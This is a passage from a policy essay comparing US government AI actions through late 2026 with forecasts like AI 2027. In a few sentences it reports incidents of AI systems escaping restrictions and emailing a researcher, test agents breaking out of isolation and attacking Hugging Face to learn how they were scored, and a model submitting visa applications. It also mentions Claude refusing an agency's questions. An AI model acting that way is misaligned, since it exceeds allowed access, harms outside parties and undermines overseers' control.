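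They also disagree about how soon the technology to verify a deal could be ready. In April 2025 the Harrises wrote that tamper-proof monitoring built into chips was years away, and that a deal without it, based on trust, was unacceptable. In July 2026 Alexander expected data center monitoring equipment to take one or two years. The two estimates concern somewhat different devices, and work on them may have advanced since the first. If Alexander is right, a president who became alarmed in 2028 could have a verified deal by 2030. If the wait is much longer, the president would have to choose between racing and slowing down without knowing what China was doing.

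## US government actions up to December 2026 compared with the forecasts

By December 4, 2026, the US government had shut Anthropic out of defense work, restricted access to one new model, asked for a second to be delayed, signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and set up a task force to deal with them. It had not merged the leading AI companies, taken ownership of one, or moved chips from one to another. The actions it took are milder than the main events in the forecasts, but several came earlier than their equivalents in *AI 2027*.

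### Events that resemble the forecast triggers

Aschenbrenner expected demonstrations frightening enough to change minds in Washington. The nearest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. According to Wong and Shroff's Atlantic article *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, the model could match elite state-sponsored hackers at carrying out cyberattacks. In one test it got around its restrictions, gained broad internet access and emailed a researcher. Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

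Officials talked more about the DPA after the announcement, but the public response was an executive order in June on voluntary testing. There were also reports in early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to *The Cairo Review*. *AI 2027* describes a similar event in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2's hacking ability and they add security rules to its contract. But OpenBrain briefs a few officials in secret, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, so Congress, foreign governments and voters learned about it at about the same time as most of the executive branch.

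In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach "Critical," the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited release and restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group. The closest parallel is the release of Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027*, which officials also accept because of the company's safeguards.

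The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is closer to Aschenbrenner's other example, a model that hacks critical systems on its own. OpenAI was testing supposedly isolated agents on cyber tasks when they broke into the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. That motive is less frightening than Agent-4's plan to make its successor loyal to itself, but the evidence of misbehavior is much stronger, because the attack had a victim outside OpenAI, while OpenBrain's researchers have only suspicious signs.

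Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. The administration's September accord with the companies seems to address it too. In December the signatories agreed to announce controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, four hospital deaths help produce a new law. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the White House relied on the companies' promises instead of a new law.

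Employees' warnings have had less effect than *AI 2027* would suggest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that some OpenAI employees began to doubt the company's safety strategy after three safety researchers left. Trump does not share such fears and says that nobody can slow AI's development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In the scenario, a leaked memo draws in the public and Congress by revealing something the company was hiding, while a resignation that repeats a familiar warning gives officials no new fact to respond to.

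No company or agency has publicly confirmed that China stole the weights of a leading American model. The Cairo Review says officials may have had classified evidence of Chinese access to Mythos's abilities when they restricted a related model in June, but doubts that this was their main reason. Aschenbrenner had predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by about June 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check this, and a theft could also have gone undetected. But his forecast of The Project depends on officials discovering the spying and Congress hearing of it, which had not happened.

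### Where the actions fall in the order of control

The table places the government's main actions in the order of control introduced at the start.

| Action | Date | Place in the order of control | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the DPA against Anthropic | Early 2026 | A forced contract, which officials did not carry out | *AI 2027*'s emergency plan of August 2027, although that concerns compute |
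| Exclusion of Anthropic from defense work | March 2026 | Defense contracts, used as a punishment | None |
| Executive order on testing before release | June 2026 | Voluntary commitments and testing | Cheng and Katzke's milder measures |
| Restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 | June 2026 | A temporary veto, close to licensing | Cheng and Katzke's controls on uses |
| Talk of public stakes in AI companies | From June 2026 | Minority ownership, with little or no control | Cheng and Katzke's minority stake |
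| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | The 2023 pledges that Aschenbrenner cited |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Voluntary commitments, with pressure to report incidents | Cheng and Katzke's oversight measures |

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation falls outside this order because consumer and competition law applies to every industry. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not cause it.

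### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses," according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the DPA, reportedly suggesting that it would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. After negotiations failed, he instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from defense contracts and subcontracts.

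Hegseth's March 3 decision relied on two laws, one on the security of federal purchasing and one on defense contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under the defense contracting law was illegal. She called it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the purchasing law, two to one.

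The two courts disagreed less than these results suggest. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive and that the defense contracting law might require a bad motive, but it held that the purchasing law did not. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge read both laws as requiring malice.

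The Pentagon needed only one ruling in its favor to stop using Anthropic's products. It has done so, and Anthropic was still contesting the appeals court's decision in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the government agree to an Oversight Committee to avoid a fight over the Defense Production Act. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Act, but the two sides went to court instead of settling. The Pentagon lost a supplier without gaining any say over how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic kept its rules but lost the work.

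Other suppliers probably explain much of this. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and others, so it had less reason to compel Anthropic than a White House would have to compel the one company far ahead of its rivals. The government also applied the principle inconsistently, since the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Mythos.

The case is also evidence on whether courts can restrain a president during rapid AI progress. Almost seven months passed between Hegseth's decision and the appeals court's ruling. In *AI 2027*, seven months separate the first superhuman AI programmer from the Oversight Committee, so a lawsuit of this length would have ended too late to matter. The appeals court's ruling, unlike Lin's, fits the scenario's picture of deferential judges, because it resolved ambiguities in the government's favor on national security grounds.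 Companies that depend on defense contracts have a reason to pay more attention to the appeals court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the court's reading might let officials exclude any American supplier whose limits on use conflict with what the government says it needs.

### Control over the release of models

The June executive order's voluntary review lasts 30 days, compared with a reported 90 in an earlier proposal. The government withdrew a version of the order in late May and issued a slightly modified one soon afterwards, which suggests that officials disagreed about how far to go. Companies may feel less free than the text implies. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and constant consultation about major launches.

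Officials soon went beyond the order. In June they imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because of possible vulnerabilities in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and the company temporarily closed access to the model. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. *The Doomsday Moat*, from the commentator's newsletter Notes from the Circus, reports that OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

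No scenario described officials vetoing individual products ad hoc like this. In *AI 2027*, officials let OpenBrain sell access to Agent-3-mini despite the bioweapon test, whereas the real government interfered with a release over a much smaller danger. The scenario may therefore underestimate how willing officials are to delay a product, especially when a large company such as Amazon complains to them.

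However, a rule about releases would not cover the systems that matter most in AI 2027, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-4 to itself. A company could fully comply with the June order and still keep such systems internal indefinitely.

### Public stakes in AI companies

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of making Americans partners in the AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, a much stronger version of the idea, would impose a one-time 50% tax on certain companies, payable in stock, and a public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

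OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. The company suggested that its American rivals give up similar stakes, but Anthropic has held no comparable talks with the administration. The precedent is the government's stake in Intel, which it obtained by converting $8.9 billion in promised subsidies into shares.

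Cheng and Katzke listed a minority stake as a way to protect national security, but the arguments for stakes in 2026 were mostly about who should share in the profits. A 5% nonvoting stake would give the government less influence over training than a single clause in a defense contract. Sanders's bill is the exception, because half the shares and a block of directors would amount to control. It would go straight to the last row of the order, skipping the steps between.

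The government's spending is also far below what Aschenbrenner predicted. The largest sum linked to a national effort is a reported $46 billion request for a "sovereign AI arsenal." Even if Congress approved all of it, that would be less than 5% of one trillion dollars, and he expected several trillion.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. The companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do, internal teams to run those controls, and outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump calls the accord "morally binding," but no law enforces it.

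The independent committee is part of the company's own board and includes no government officials. It reviews whether the company is keeping its promises, whereas the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* decides whether to keep using a suspect AI system. The accord also leaves each company to run its own controls, so it does not combine their work.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump has begun using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," a term he has said he is banning, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Aschenbrenner predicted that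 officials would come to believe in superintelligence as he defined it, but their use of the word is no evidence that they do.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability," according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It did not discuss new laws or rules, but its leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

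Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for the companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). If it works, it would address the loss of visibility that The Cairo Review lists as a possible trigger. It would also make officials less likely to learn of a dangerous system from a newspaper, as most of Congress does in *AI 2027*. The choice of leaders supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI would become a matter for the national security state. The Energy Department, which runs testing or oversight in the later scenarios, has no comparable role in the Force's announced plans.

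The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Its stated aim is to stop foreign governments, criminals and companies from misusing AI, and one of its six tasks is to advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation," according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This resembles the early part of *AI 2027*, where officials mostly protect American AI from outsiders and leave decisions about training to the company. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the AI companies, which would give Congress a larger role than it has in the scenario before the leak.

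On December 3, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee should aim to have met. The participants also repeated the government's view, which may be right, that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Officials in *AI 2027* also hear alarming results, conclude that the danger is manageable and carry on.

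### The timetable

Neither forecast had failed by December 2026, because the window for The Project had only just opened and the Oversight Committee was not due until October 2027. Aschenbrenner's prediction for 2026/27, that officials would begin asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, looks partly right. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner also described a somber mood, which the President did not show in public.

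In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The grading covers very little government action, because the government's first significant step in the scenario comes in late 2026. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

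The committee appears in the scenario 30 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would be roughly 46 months (30 ÷ 0.65), or February 2029. Kokotajlo's more recent median forecast for the full automation of AI research is about the same time, the end of 2028. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so a different president might well make the decision. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65%, but AI progress could speed up once AI systems do more of the research.

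The government took its milder steps before AI had advanced as far as the forecasts assumed. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract more than a year before OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Officials in the scenario consider using the DPA in August 2027, and Hegseth threatened to use it about a year and a half earlier. If officials turn to such powers in ordinary contract disputes, it would be a mistake to push back the forecast date of every government action because AI progress is slower. This argument is weaker for a merger or a joint committee, which would demand far more of officials and companies than a threat.

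### How commentators judge the forecasts

Several commentators think events are confirming Aschenbrenner's forecast. Wong and Shroff wrote that he "may have been prescient," citing Hegseth's threat. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, the journalist Kevin Roose worries that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks the government is unlikely to seize OpenAI or Anthropic but that nationalization has already begun, if the term includes equity stakes, export controls, dependence on government purchasing and national security vetoes.

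Kalash's definition broadens the forecast enough for it to count as fulfilled. The Cairo Review is more careful. It considers soft nationalization under way and formal nationalization still distant, and expects the companies to remain private while operating more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure. This supports Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, which would also require the companies to give up control of their most advanced work. None had done so by December 2026.

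Others see little sign of a takeover. No merger had happened by December, seven months after Dubach's provisional verdict. Altman said in March that it might be better for a government to build AGI, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory." Inc. Russia reported that he later told employees about three ways control of advanced AI might develop. The first was an international inspection agency. In the second, the large laboratories would join or work under a single body that supplied models to member countries. In the third, one company would gain enough power to cut off the others' computing. None of these is an American government project, though the second would need support from governments.

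*The Doomsday Moat* argues that current methods will not lead to AGI and that OpenAI offered the government a stake because it may someday need a bailout. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recommend a takeover in a similar situation. In the major scenarios, the government steps in because AI succeeds too quickly. A financial collapse could also put an AI company into public ownership, as bankruptcy did with General Motors, even if officials did not believe in superintelligence.

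Calls for public control are weak evidence that it is coming. Adam Thierer, who opposes it, argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually produces such demands. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he does not trust a few very rich men with what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 against trusting startups with the technology, but he wanted to hand it to the national security state. The dispute with Anthropic has since shown how that state reacts when a developer refuses its demands.
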